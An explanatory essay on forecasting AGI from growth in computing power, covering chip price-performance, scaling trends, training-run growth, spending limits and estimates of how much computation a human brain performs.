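# Can computing power keep growing without biological hardware, and what does that mean for when AGI arrives?

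## What does growth in computing power mean, and how could it date AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the intellectual work humans can do. Forecasters have tried to date its arrival by polling researchers, running prediction markets and extending trends in what AI systems achieve. Another influential approach starts from computing power, because AI models have tended to perform better when developers used more computation to train them. A forecaster can guess how much computation AGI would take, project the growth of computing hardware, and find the year when hardware could supply that much.

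A date for AGI based on growth in computing power holds only if that growth continues. Nearly all computing today happens on silicon chips, and engineers cannot keep shrinking a chip's transistors (the tiny switches that do its work) forever. The human brain, the only general intelligence we know exists, is made of living tissue. The date therefore depends on whether non-living hardware can provide enough growth. The answer depends on what exactly is growing.

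### The units

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part, such as multiplying 3.7 by 2.5. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, the chip AI companies spent the most on in 2023 and 2024, runs at up to about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP/s. That speed is derived from price and performance figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, and it applies to numbers that take up 16 bits of memory each. The same chip is slower on 32-bit numbers, so published speeds are comparable only if they use the same number format.

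Training compute is an amount, the total FLOP used to train one model, while FLOP/s is a rate. A common rule of thumb for language models allows six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on at least 300 billion tokens, according to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk. By that rule, its training compute was roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

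Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. As a rule of thumb, it takes two FLOP per parameter for each token, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token for GPT-3. That is tiny compared with the compute used in training, but it is needed again for every token and every user. Inference compute also makes progress harder to measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, attributes much of the recent improvement on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) to the use of more expensive models, although the price of reaching any fixed score has fallen five- to tenfold a year.

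Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it in FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar for GPUs, the chips that run most AI. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, so a dollar bought about 4 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Price-performance can improve even as chips get more expensive. In constant dollars, Nvidia's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016, but Epoch AI estimates its performance at roughly 200 times the P100's.

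Energy efficiency is the number of FLOP a chip performs per joule. The H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, according to Robi Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, which predates Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. At full speed, the chip draws about 700 watts.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since some reference year. For example, if improvements since 2023 let developers reach a given result with a quarter of the computation (an invented figure), a run of 10^26 FLOP today counts as 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms. A substrate is the physical material that does the computing, usually silicon in a computer and living cells in a brain. Asterisk mentions a team at Tsinghua University that claims to have made a 0.34-nanometre transistor from graphene and molybdenum disulfide instead of silicon.

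### Better chips, more chips, larger runs

People use "growth in computing power" for at least three things, which grow at very different rates. The first is the speed of chips. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the 16-bit speed of AI hardware has risen by 36% a year. The second is the total computing power of the chips companies buy. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, a figure that includes the improvement in the chips themselves. The third is the amount of computation used in a single training run, which for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than chip speed.

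One identity ties these together:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

If "dollars spent" means the purchase price of the chips, the second term unpacks further:

FLOP per dollar = price-performance × seconds of running × share of the chips on the run × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it delivers in practice. Chips in training spend a good deal of time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Asterisk put utilisation in 2023 at 30 to 75% at best.

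In an example with round numbers, a company spends $2.6 billion on H100s at $26,000 each and gets 100,000 chips, with a combined peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. It uses all of them for one training run lasting 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, at 40% utilisation. The run uses 10^20 × 10^7 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over a thousand times the GPT-3 figure and about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP for each dollar spent on chips. If the company uses half its chips to serve customers instead, the run is half as large. If it waits for chips with twice the price-performance, the same money buys a run twice as large.

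The example also shows why published costs for training runs can differ so much. The company still owns the chips when the run ends. If they last four years, a four-month run uses up a twelfth of their life, worth about $220 million, and some analysts would count only that amount as the run's chip cost. Servers, buildings and electricity are extra under either method. When costs are counted per run, a longer run costs more, and growth in training compute should roughly equal growth in cost times growth in price-performance. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. The product is 5.2, close to the fivefold growth it reports for training compute, though the trends cover different periods, so the match is only rough.

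Some of the factors cannot grow indefinitely. A developer cannot use more than all of its chips for a run, and utilisation cannot exceed 100%. There is also limited room to lengthen runs, since the largest models already took months to train in 2023 and Asterisk doubted that companies would find it profitable to spend years on one. Growth over a decade or more therefore has to come from more spending or better price-performance.

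### From an amount of computing to a date

Forecasts that use these quantities go by the name of compute-centric models. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, find that such models, like prediction markets, now put their central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. (Language models drafted most of that report's text, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it.) The reasoning behind a compute-centric date comes down to three claims:

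1. AGI needs some amount of computation, which forecasters can estimate at least roughly.
2. The supply of computing will reach that amount in some year.
3. The hardware can physically supply it.

Given all three, the number of years to wait is the logarithm of (amount needed ÷ largest run today), divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If today's largest run is the 4 × 10^26 FLOP run from the example and AGI needs, for illustration, 10^30 FLOP, the gap is a factor of 2,500. At fivefold growth a year, it closes in just under five years. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher, 10^33 FLOP, the wait lengthens by only a little over four years. This is why forecasters who know the requirement only to within several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) still give a date. Their dates are very sensitive to a slowdown, however, because the same error in the requirement shifts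 the date by more years when growth is slower.

Many people who doubt these forecasts think AGI depends on a new idea rather than on an amount of computation. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news outlet Cybernews, reported by Playtech in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient. The sample is small, and a respondent could expect a breakthrough and still think AGI will need a great deal of computing. But the doubt has a basis in measurements. Under the scaling law that OpenAI found in 2020, ten times the compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the right answer, by about 11%. As Asterisk concedes, it is hard to say what an 11% lower loss means in terms of ability, and no equivalent law gives the loss at which a model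 becomes generally intelligent.

Other sceptics accept that enough computing power would produce AGI but deny, for economic and industrial reasons, that it will be available on schedule. Sarma and colleagues assume in most of their analysis that investment and scaling continue, but they list possible causes of another "AI winter", a long lull in progress: a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation. Any of these would delay AGI, possibly by a long time, without showing that it was impossible.

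The claim about physics has critics, including the computer scientist Tim Dettmers, who argues that physical limits will stop conventional hardware short of AGI. A 2023 essay in Asterisk raised a milder version of this concern. Transistors were nearing the size at which random heat would flip them on and off, and over twenty years the speed of memory had grown 30-fold while that of chips' arithmetic had grown 90,000-fold. In the essay's most pessimistic scenario, with memory as the bottleneck, training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030, and a "GPT-5" would arrive in 2040. That scenario has proved too pessimistic. At the trend of fivefold growth a year, training compute passes the threefold limit within the first year, and by late 2025 RAND's staff were drafting their report with GPT-5.1, though a model's name is not a measure of its compute. Some physical limit still exists,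 but how far away it is remains disputed.

### What counts as AGI

The amount of computation in the first claim depends on what the machine has to be able to do, and forecasters differ on this. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as a system that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about two stricter conditions. The first, high-level machine intelligence, is met when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The second, full automation of labour, is met when every occupation is fully automatable.

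Surveyed researchers put full automation decades later than high-level machine intelligence, although the two sound almost alike. If machines beat people at every task, it is hard to see which occupation would be left over. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, a gap of 69 years. AI Impacts repeated the questions in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the dates had moved up to 2042 and 2098, which still left a gap of 56 years.

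Nobody quite knows why the gap is so wide. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation doesn't fit well with the survey, which asked when occupations could be automated, not when they would be. According to Portfolio, the survey team calls the reason unclear and suspects that differences in definition and wording account for part of the gap. Sarma and colleagues note that framing a question differently, while keeping the same definition, can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. The respondents may also be unrepresentative. Only about 10% of those invited to the latest survey replied, and the survey team thinks it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

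A forecast date for AGI means little unless the forecaster defines AGI, and with a looser definition the date can even lie in the past. Cybernews described AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. Under that definition, 22.3% of its respondents said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech. The two surveys questioned different people, so definition alone does not explain the gap between "already here" and 2098. It comes much closer to explaining the 56-year gap between the two AI Impacts questions, since both went to the same pool of researchers.

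### Why biology comes in

The human brain enters the argument in two ways, the first as a yardstick for how much computation AGI needs. Nobody has built a machine that everyone accepts as AGI, so nobody can measure this directly. The brain shows that some finite amount of physical activity is enough, and forecasters have tried to express that amount in FLOP/s, but their estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, which Sarma and colleagues count among the most influential forecasts, takes its name from this idea.

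The brain is also a rival kind of hardware. It runs on about 20 watts, a thirty-fifth of what a single H100 draws, and training a large model takes tens of thousands of such chips. Some people conclude that living tissue can do something chips cannot, and that reaching AGI may involve living neurons. As Asterisk points out, no physical law requires computation to use transistors.

But the brain's 20 watts show only that general intelligence can run on very little power. A machine that needed a thousand times as much could still do the same work, provided that somebody could supply the power and pay for it. The brain's efficiency would rule out silicon only if the gap were too wide for any affordable amount of electricity to cover, or if the brain did something that no amount of FLOP could reproduce. At an H100's efficiency, 20 watts would provide about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is either far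 below what a brain does or roughly level with it, depending on which estimate of the brain's computing power one accepts.

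## How fast has computing capacity grown, and why?

The H100 can perform 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule because of six decades of work on smaller transistors and, more recently, chip designs that suit the arithmetic of AI. But better chips explain only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. Most of the rest came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer.

### Moore, Dennard and Koomey

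In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, and the industry kept to that pace for so long that people call it Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Nvidia's H100 chip had 80 billion in 2022, a doubling about every two years.

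Transistor counts on AI chips alone have grown a little more slowly. Nvidia's P100 had 15.3 billion transistors in 2016, and the count doubled about every 2.5 years from then until the H100, partly because the chip became a third larger. The B200 of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, but part of that increase comes from joining two pieces of silicon so that they work as one chip. Each piece is close to the largest size that chip-printing machines can handle.

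Moore counted transistors. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why smaller transistors also made computers faster without making them hotter. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and the voltage it runs on, by a factor k. Its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) also falls by k, and it can switch k times as often. The power it uses is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

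which changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k². The transistor's area shrinks by 1/k² too, so each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. With k = 1.4, a typical step from one generation to the next, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, on the same power.

Dennard scaling depends on lowering the voltage at every step, and around 2005 the voltage mostly stopped falling. Transistors leak some current even when they are off. Running them at a lower voltage also requires lowering the threshold at which they switch on, and the leakage grows roughly tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts of reduction in that threshold. With the supply stuck near one volt, the same shrink fits twice as many transistors into the same area but leaves the power of each unchanged, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Manufacturers responded by holding down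 clock speeds, the rate at which a chip steps through its work. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004, and an H100 today runs at under 2 gigahertz. People who say Moore's law died in 2005 usually mean Dennard scaling, since the number of transistors per chip kept rising.

The energy efficiency of computing is improving more slowly than it used to. Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues reported in 2011 that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, a trend now called Koomey's law. Koomey later found that after 2000 the doubling time for a computer at full load had lengthened to more than two and a half years. This slowdown reduces the efficiency gain over a decade from 80-fold to about 14-fold.

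### What kept AI chips improving

Once clock speeds stalled, designers used the extra transistors to do more things at once. Slower circuits can run on a lower voltage, and power depends on the square of the voltage, so many slow arithmetic units get more done per joule than one fast unit. This requires work that divides into pieces that can be computed independently. Video-game graphics, which GPUs were built to draw, divide this way, and so do neural networks. Nearly all of a neural network's work is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and a chip can calculate every entry of the product separately. An H100 GPU has almost 17,000 simple arithmetic units.

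Designers then built circuits specifically for matrix multiplication. Fetching a number from memory takes far more energy than multiplying it, so using each number many times per fetch saves energy. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications but involves only 2n² numbers, so each number is used n times. A matrix unit loads small blocks of both matrices and completes all the multiplications between them before fetching more. Nvidia's first chip with matrix units was the V100 of 2017. Its matrix units reached 125 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, compared with about 31 trillion for its ordinary units.

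Using shorter numbers has also made chips faster. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and the usual formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. The overview also says the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, the gain is only about eightfold if both chips use 16-bit numbers, so the remaining factor of about two probably comes from the H100's 8-bit mode, which the P100 lacks. This trend can't continue for long, because two more halvings would take a 4-bit format down to a single bit. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink the formats further.

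To keep the arithmetic units supplied with data, designers use high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips placed close enough to the processor for thousands of short wires to carry data in parallel. This memory is now the most expensive component of an AI chip. Even so, according to Nvidia's specifications, 16-bit arithmetic became about 47 times faster between the P100 and the H100, while memory became less than five times faster.

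### What a dollar and a joule buy now

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, a gain of 32% a year. The previous section used Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year, which covers only chips sold since 2023 and has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. To calculate that figure, Epoch AI weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it and multiplied operations by their length in bits, which cancels out the gain from using shorter numbers.

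Price-performance rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved from the H100 to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because most of the gain came from that one changeover, a trend fitted to these twelve quarters is a weak guide to the next decade, and the slower long-run rate is probably safer to project.

Price-performance also depends on the seller's profit margin. Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025. But Google designs that chip for itself, and Epoch AI prices it at roughly what Google pays its suppliers, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. If competition cut that margin, price-performance would jump without any change to the chips.

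Estimates of energy efficiency are less consistent. Rahman estimated in 2024 that leading AI chips become 40% more efficient each year, which would double their efficiency in about 2.1 years. Epoch AI's more recent overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, and these two figures can't both be right. The overview also reports that the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. That is a doubling every 2.5 years, which is closer to the slower figure and to the pace Koomey found for computers in general after 2000.

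Performance per watt and performance per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips draws roughly as much power as it used to. A company that doubles its spending on chips therefore needs about twice the electricity, even if the new chips are more efficient.

### Training runs, clusters and the world's chips

In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition model from the University of Toronto, took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a billion times as much. Its training run is the largest Epoch AI lists. Newer models may well have used more, but their developers publish little about it.

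Estimates of the yearly growth rate depend on the models and years they cover. For notable AI models since 2010, Epoch AI finds 4.4-fold growth a year and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds 4.1-fold. For leading language models, Epoch AI's data show fivefold growth, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Small differences in these rates compound, so ten years of fivefold growth gives about seven times as much computing as ten years of 4.1-fold growth.

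The measured growth rate also depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because most of their computation went into simulating games. Including them would make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Growth among the largest models did slow around 2018. This may be because runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters that few developers had, but Epoch AI is not confident in that explanation.

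The clusters grew more slowly than the training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compiled data on over 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, the largest of which had more than 100,000 chips and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. According to Epoch AI's summary, each year the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold while their power needs and hardware costs doubled. These figures suggest that performance per dollar and per watt each rose by about 25% a year, though the estimate is rough because the figures are rounded.

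More recent records have come faster. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The current leader is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by xAI's successor SpaceXAI, with a capacity that Epoch AI estimates is equal to 1.5 million H100s. These records come from a handful of sites over two years, so they are a poor measure of the industry as a whole.

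Analysts have to estimate the world's total computing capacity from chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses company accounts, prices and press reports to estimate how many chips the main designers have delivered. It then converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed on 8-bit numbers with the H100's. Most of its estimates for individual chips have 90% intervals about a factor of two wide. The totals include chips that have since worn out and some that are still waiting to be installed.

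On this basis, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Of these, 16 million were running by then if chips take three months to come online, or 12 million if they take six. At the H100's 16-bit speed, 16 million have a combined speed of 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If they could all work on one job at 40% utilisation, they would repeat Grok 4's training in under a day. Most of the world's AI chips are used for other things, so a developer can still enlarge its training runs by using a bigger share of them.

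The total tripled during 2025, but growth seems to have slowed. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (interval 2.7 to 4.1). That average included 2023, when sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI now puts growth since 2024 at the 2.5-fold rate given earlier. It sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia releases its next generation of chips, Rubin. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year.

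### How much came from better chips

Epoch AI found that the compute used to train the largest models has grown 4.17-fold per year since 2018. The growth came from faster chips, more chips and longer training runs. Each year, the chips were 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and the runs lasted 1.53 times as long. These factors multiply to 3.65 rather than 4.17 because not every model has data for all three.

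Estimating how much spending contributed requires converting chip counts into dollars. The combined speed of the chips in a run grew 2.38-fold a year (1.69 × 1.41). If the speed a dollar buys rose at its long-run rate of 1.32-fold a year, the value of the chips in a run must have grown 1.81-fold a year (1.69 × 1.41 ÷ 1.32).

The three growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms.

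| | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Share of growth | Gain over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 1.81× | 0.26 | 46% | 63× |
| Run length | 1.53× | 0.18 | 33% | 20× |
| Price-performance | 1.32× | 0.12 | 21% | 7× |
| All three | 3.65× | 0.56 | 100% | about 8,600× |

Better chips therefore account for about a fifth of the growth, though other methods give somewhat higher shares. The share is 27% if one counts the speed of each chip instead of its speed per dollar, and 31% if price-performance rose by 49% a year throughout. The previous section's figures for cost per run and price-performance, 3.5-fold and 1.49-fold, give 24%, as does the growth of the leading supercomputers. Better utilisation may also have contributed about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

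These shares measure how much each quantity grew, but not what would have happened without better chips. Companies might not have spent so much if computing had stayed as expensive as it was in 2018. In that case, some of the growth credited to spending is due to better chips.

Run length is likely to stop growing first. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and may overtake one who is still training. On the current trend, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, although developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

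Spending growth matters much more than chip improvement. In the previous section's example, the largest run had to grow 2,500-fold to reach AGI, which took just under five years at fivefold growth a year. If chips stopped improving but spending per run kept growing 3.5-fold a year, it would take a little over six years. If spending per run stayed constant and chips kept improving by 49% a year, it would take almost 20 years, or 28 at the long-run rate of 32%. A forecast based on recent growth in training compute therefore depends mostly on future spending, and growth could slow sharply for economic reasons even while it was still physically possible to improve chips.

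One reason to expect such a slowdown is that a company can't grow faster than its industry forever. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year through 2025, faster than the world's. This was possible because OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the AI computing power then running. Epoch AI considers a case in which the two start at 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's total triples. Within five years, they would have about 80% of the total. After that, they could grow no faster than the industry, and for the industry to grow fourfold a year, investment would have to more than double annually. AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it doubled every year, it would equal all of world output in under seven years.

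If investment levelled off, computing capacity would still grow for some time, but more slowly. Suppose the world's stock has just tripled from 1 unit to 3, so the latest year's spending bought 2 units. If spending stays flat and chips improve by 30% a year, the next year adds 2.6 units and the stock grows by 87%. The stock grows by 60% the year after and 49% the year after that, and growth keeps falling towards 30% as long as old chips stay in service. At 30% a year, a tenfold increase in the stock would take almost nine years, compared with about two at the 2025 rate.

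## How much computing does a human brain do?

The AI chips running at the end of 2025 had a combined speed of about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That equals more than a billion human brains on the lowest estimates of the brain's computing speed, and about sixteen on some of the highest.

Many AGI forecasts rely on an estimate from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* After consulting more than 30 experts, he concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, calls his numbers back-of-the-envelope, and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

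### Why nobody has measured it

Carlsmith estimates how much computing would be enough to do the brain's cognitive tasks. A brain has no FLOP to count, because it doesn't add and multiply numbers with fractional parts. Carlsmith compares measuring a brain in FLOP to asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to. That question has no clear answer, but an engineer could work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job. A cleverer design might need much less computing than Carlsmith estimates.

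Estimating how much computing a brain does requires knowing what its neurons do. A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites. When its voltage crosses a threshold, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, along another fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. Neuroscientists can record spikes from only a limited number of neurons at once, and they can't record or stimulate all the synapses of even one. The worm *C. elegans* has just 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet in 2020 no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and a lack of computing power does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

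Better recordings might not settle the question either. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and change anything in it, which no one can do with a brain. The methods found interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

### Counting synapses and spikes

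The most common method is to count the signals that arrive at synapses and assign each one a cost:

FLOP/s = neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons (the best count is 86 billion), each with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The average firing rate is harder to measure, because recordings tend to pick out the most active cells. Energy use provides a check. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the energy supply of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can sustain an average of only about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, and that a rate of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith assumes 0.1 to 1 spike per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second.

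A spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can represent that with one addition, or one FLOP. But the effect of a real spike builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP to reproduce this. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP as his upper figure, to cover anything he may have missed. The total is then between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

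Many older estimates use the same multiplication, so their agreement is little evidence that the method is sound. They also tend to assume firing rates that are too high. In 1998, Nick Bostrom arrived at 10^17 operations per second by assuming 100 spikes per second, far more than Lennie's energy budget allows. With one spike per second, his estimate would have been 10^15.

The formula leaves out the work of deciding when a neuron should fire. This work can be significant even though neurons are thousands of times rarer than synapses, because a computer model may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, whether or not it fires. A simple model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per neuron per tenth of a millisecond,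 or about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this model is more detailed than necessary and uses that figure as his upper estimate for firing decisions.

Some evidence indicates that simple models are enough. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that drive its muscles, and models with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produce nearly the same rhythms. This suggests that a machine could do the circuit's job without copying every detail. But researchers may have succeeded with these circuits because the circuits are unusually simple. Carlsmith suspects the bigger reason is that researchers can easily measure the circuits' inputs and outputs, which is much harder to do deep in the cortex.

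### Dendrites, learning and chemistry

Assumptions about dendrites can change the estimate of how much computing a brain does by a factor of a million. Simple models treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body. Real dendrites can produce their own spikes, and they combine signals in more complicated ways than adding them.

Carlsmith gives an argument, suggested by Dario Amodei, that modeling dendrites adds little computation. If each addition takes one FLOP and each threshold-like operation takes ten, a model without dendrites needs 1,010 FLOP for a neuron with 1,000 inputs, because it adds up the inputs and applies one threshold. If the model includes ten dendritic branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own threshold, and the cell body then adds the ten results and applies a final threshold. This takes 1,120 FLOP, or 11% more. Dendrites branch like a tree,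 so a neuron can't have more branches than inputs, and the computation can rise at most about elevenfold.

The elevenfold limit may not hold for the synapse count above, because it assumes that the computer updates every input at every time step, whereas that count includes computation only when a spike arrives. If the computer also has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, a hundred or a thousand branches per neuron could make the total a hundred or a thousand times larger.

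In 2020, David Beniaguev and his colleagues found evidence that simulating a neuron takes much more computing. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron. This took a network with seven layers, which needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, over a million times as much as Izhikevich's model needs. Most of the difficulty came from one kind of receptor, NMDA. When the team removed its effects, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

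Carlsmith does not give this result much weight. Beniaguev's team thought a smaller network might well do the same job, and predicting every spike may be more than the brain's tasks require. Predicting a system can also take more computation than the system could be used to perform. Forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, for example, even though a hurricane can't be used to do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev's team proposed a more direct test, teaching a living cortical neuron to recognise handwritten digits. If one neuron could learn that, the high estimates would be much more believable.

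Learning is another large uncertainty. Under the classic Hebbian rules, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the neurons it connects, and each update takes perhaps three to five FLOP. Training methods like those used for artificial neural networks would roughly double the computation needed to run the network. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which leaves his overall range unchanged. But if every synapse needed an update each millisecond, even one FLOP per update would bring the total to between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s. Kording has suggested that the brain also learns by adjusting its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell membrane, and these greatly outnumber synapses.

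Chemical signals other than synaptic transmission probably add little to the brain's total computation. Neurons release molecules such as oxytocin that spread through surrounding tissue and affect groups of cells. These signals clearly matter for behaviour, but they are slow and infrequent. An oxytocin neuron releases about one packet of the molecule every few seconds. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, although some glia do process information.

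Chemistry gives a very high figure only if we assume that individual molecules inside neurons do the computing. Such estimates are hardly reliable enough to use. Carlsmith lists Jack Tuszynski's 2006 estimate, based on protein tubes inside cells, as 10^21 FLOP/s, while Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) lists an estimate from the same author and year as 10^28.

### Starting from the retina, energy or wiring

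Some estimates don't depend on what happens inside a neuron. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers could already write programs that do similar work, such as detecting edges and movement. He estimated that matching a retina takes about 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is very roughly 100,000 times as large, so he put the whole brain at 10^14 calculations per second.

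The method assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram as the retina. The retina may be a poor guide, since signals pass through it almost entirely in one direction, while much of the brain is full of feedback. It is also unclear how closely Moravec's programs match a real retina. Recent neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells use at least 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. About a million cells send signals from the retina to the brain, so if each needed its own network, one retina would take 10^13 FLOP/s and the brain 10^18, ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith considers this weak evidence, and he gives less weight to all estimates based on brain regions than to the synapse count.

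The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit on how much computing it does. Erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. With 20 watts, the brain can erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits per second. (Carlsmith cites about 2 × 10^22 from Anders Sandberg, but Sandberg's calculation uses less than half the correct energy per bit.) If each FLOP's worth of work erases at least one bit, the brain does no more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. A computation can in principle avoid erasing bits, so the limit isn't certain, but Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more than this.

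The brain probably operates far below this ceiling. Simon Laughlin and his colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and nerve cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy per bit. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives about 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 bits per second. These numbers are within Carlsmith's range for the synapse count, although a bit is not a FLOP.

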